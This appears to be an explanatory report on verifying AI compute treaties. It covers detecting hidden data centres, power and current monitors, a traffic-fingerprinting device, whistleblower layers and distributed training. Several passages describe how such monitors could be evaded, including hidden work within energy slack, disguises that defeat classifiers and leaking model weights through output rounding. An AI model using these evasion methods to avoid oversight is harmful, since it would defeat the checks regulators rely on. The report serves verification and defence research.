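| Accelerators, in NVIDIA H100s | Steady power use | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Time to do 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large plant, unusual for a building of that size | 28 hours |
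| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 116 days |

A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-kilowatt site. Steady demand day and night does not distinguish a data centre, since refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also draw power evenly. These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten say, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators.

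The bottom row of the table describes the same computing power as Gloria Z's hidden 1%. Even if a regulator accounted for all the computing power in every known data centre, someone could still hide that much in a shipping container elsewhere.

### Accounting for the time of known chips

Inside a declared data centre, the regulator can do the kind of subtraction that nuclear inspectors do with plutonium:

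unaccounted computing = (chips × speed × time) − work that the regulator has confirmed

As with "purposes unknown" in the nuclear agreements, the regulator doesn't have to find out what the missing operations were for. But the subtraction has to be precise. The hypothetical cluster could do 3.2×10²⁶ operations in a year, so ruling out 10²⁴ hidden operations means accounting for all but 0.3% of that total.

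Confirming the declared work is easier than confirming that nothing was left out, because a jointly trusted cluster can repeat a random sample of the declared work. If the company misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. These checks can show that the declared work happened, but not whether the chips also did work the company didn't declare.

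Chips also sit idle for innocent reasons. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, the company's nine-day run would have had about 44. The regulator would need to know whether the chips were really out of service each time. Baker and colleagues list predicting how fast an honest workload should run as an unsolved research problem.

#### Power and current

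A sensor on the power cable doesn't rely on data reported by the chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss.

Their argument starts from the fact that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an NVIDIA A100, an older accelerator, a typical training operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers that the chip was multiplying. Hidden work in a simpler number format could cost as little as 0.51. The verifier has to accept energy use at the top of the honest range, so a cheat who does the declared work at the bottom of it has 1.09 picojoules to spare for each declared operation, enough for two hidden ones. The chip's idle power varies too, which adds some more room:

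hidden operations ≤ [(highest cost − lowest cost) × declared operations + spare idle energy] ÷ cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, a chip spends 42% of its time on declared work and the other 58% on hidden work in a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. The hidden work could then reach 116% of the chip's full capacity in its declared format. This is a theoretical maximum, but the team also constructed a schedule that hid 41%.

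If the declared work fills all of the chip's time, the chip cannot have done any other work, whatever the meter shows. The company says it ran its accelerators at full rate for nine days. If the regulator can confirm that, it can rule out undeclared work on those accelerators during that time.

Giving the verifier more access, such as the right to repeat the declared work under the same conditions, lowered the limit to 5.9%. On the invented cluster, that much hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days. The measurements suggest that total energy use is far too imprecise to reveal a missing 1%, though they come from a single type of GPU and newer chips may behave differently.

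The pattern of the current is more informative than the total. In Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a probe clamped to one H200's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned what permitted work (idling and answering users' requests) looked like, without needing examples of cheating, and raised an alarm at anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

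The test was also small, using one GPU and a model of only 168 million parameters. When training ran alongside permitted work, it took at least a quarter of the GPU's time. The method depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into a 28-minute recording, the monitor completely missed one of the hidden runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip runs while they make the recording.

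Two other 2026 studies, which Kimpson summarises, trained classifiers to recognise AI training from electrical or chip readings. They also tested the classifiers against deliberate disguise, a test that Ansari had found missing from the literature. Accuracy was 97% and 98% in normal conditions, but detection fell to 43% against one disguise that was not in the classifier's training data.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

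A hidden training run is of little use to a company that can't move the trained model out of the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that the record doesn't depend on what the company's software reports.

The device would sit on the cables at the edge of the data centre. It would hash the contents of all traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the company kept the originals. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes and ask the company to reproduce the matching data and the computation behind it in a secure facility. If the company could not, the traffic must have come from something it had not declared.

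Both sides must be able to trust the device, a problem that the builders of warhead detectors also faced. The team's design does not require a processor that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives each side its own copy of the signals that matter to it. The company can check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that the company has not altered them.

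Traffic can also carry secret messages in its timing or in parts of a data packet that nobody normally reads. The device would release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite the spare fields with random numbers. If either side chose those numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues provide a design, cost estimates and a small software simulation. The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a single data-centre link typically carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a few engineers to be able to build a demonstration device in a few months. Storing a year of traffic from 100,000 GPUs would take at most 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives, which is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

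The weakest point is the text that an AI model produces for customers. Repeating a computation can give slightly different text because of rounding, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a company could hide information in them. The team estimates that a company could hide about a tenth of a bit per word fragment. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs serving customers at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have already released software for it.

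The paper does not cover hidden data centres, repeating the work, whether the declared work was legal, or guarding the building. Guarding the building is the biggest omission for an auditor, because one unmonitored cable or radio link would defeat the device. The design also does not stop hidden work whose results stay inside. A company could train a secret model and use it on site, for research for instance, and would then need to send out only short messages.

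### People, and how the layers add up

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. Each layer is meant to cover the whole problem on its own, from false declarations to hidden data centres. Baker's team expects states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, so an agreement that has to start soon would depend on the other three.

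A training run is harder to keep secret when more people work on it. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credits 287 contributors, Meta's Llama 3 paper 529 and Google's Gemini paper 1,254, and these lists leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, in confidence, so that they can notice what is missing. Verifiers would also meet staff regularly in person, which would make it harder to silence anyone. This could work well for a commercial lab, but a state could pick a small, carefully watched team, and that team could get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering.

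If three layers of checks each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 87.5%. But a team of ten loyal people in an unregistered building could evade whistleblowers, interviews and power meters, all because nobody knows to look there. A cheat will also choose the route with the weakest checks. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden facilities the part most likely to fail, but they found that existing proposals give it less attention than controlling facilities inspectors already know about.

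### Training spread over many sites

The main objection to these checks is that most of them work better on large sites, and a training run may not need one. In ordinary training, thousands of accelerators exchange results at every step, which requires very fast links within one building. Low-communication methods let each group of machines train alone for many steps before the groups combine their changes. According to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

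Those models are small. Training one on a trillion tokens would take 6×10²² operations by the usual estimate, less than 1% of model M's total. The evidence therefore doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model in this way. However, a state facing a treaty has a much stronger motive to make it work than a company that can build one large data centre. The state would also accept a lot of wasted computing. Even at half the normal efficiency, 10,000 accelerators divided among a hundred small sites would need only 19 days to perform as many operations as model M's training took.

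Each of those sites would have 100 accelerators, which puts it in the bottom row of the table above, where satellites and electricity records no longer help. Inspectors could visit any one of them and find nothing on the scale of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They were considering sites of about 5,000 chips that can together carry out a large run.

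One proposed countermeasure is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 accelerators might have fast links to one another but an outside link that is fast enough to answer users' questions and too slow for a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But low-communication training reduces the traffic that the limit is meant to block, and Ansari found no published analysis of how slow the link would have to be.

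Spreading a run over many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so Scher and Thiergart prefer to count chips rather than buildings. Baker and colleagues agree that scattered training would be hard to inspect, but they expect chip tracking and whistleblowers to remain effective. More sites also involve more landlords, delivery workers and technicians who might reveal the run. Somebody would have to add up the computing across all the sites, as they would when a customer splits a job among cloud providers.

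The chip-counting proposals cover specialised AI accelerators, so they could miss training done on consumer graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these cards out of their analysis, although they warn that low-communication training could use them. A registry of gaming computers would be enormous and very intrusive.

If every new specialised AI chip were registered immediately, inspectors would need to search only for those sold before the registry began. Each year of delay adds to that unregistered stock. The stock would slowly matter less as old chips wear out and fall behind new ones, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation a given ability requires, so the same old chips can train more capable models.
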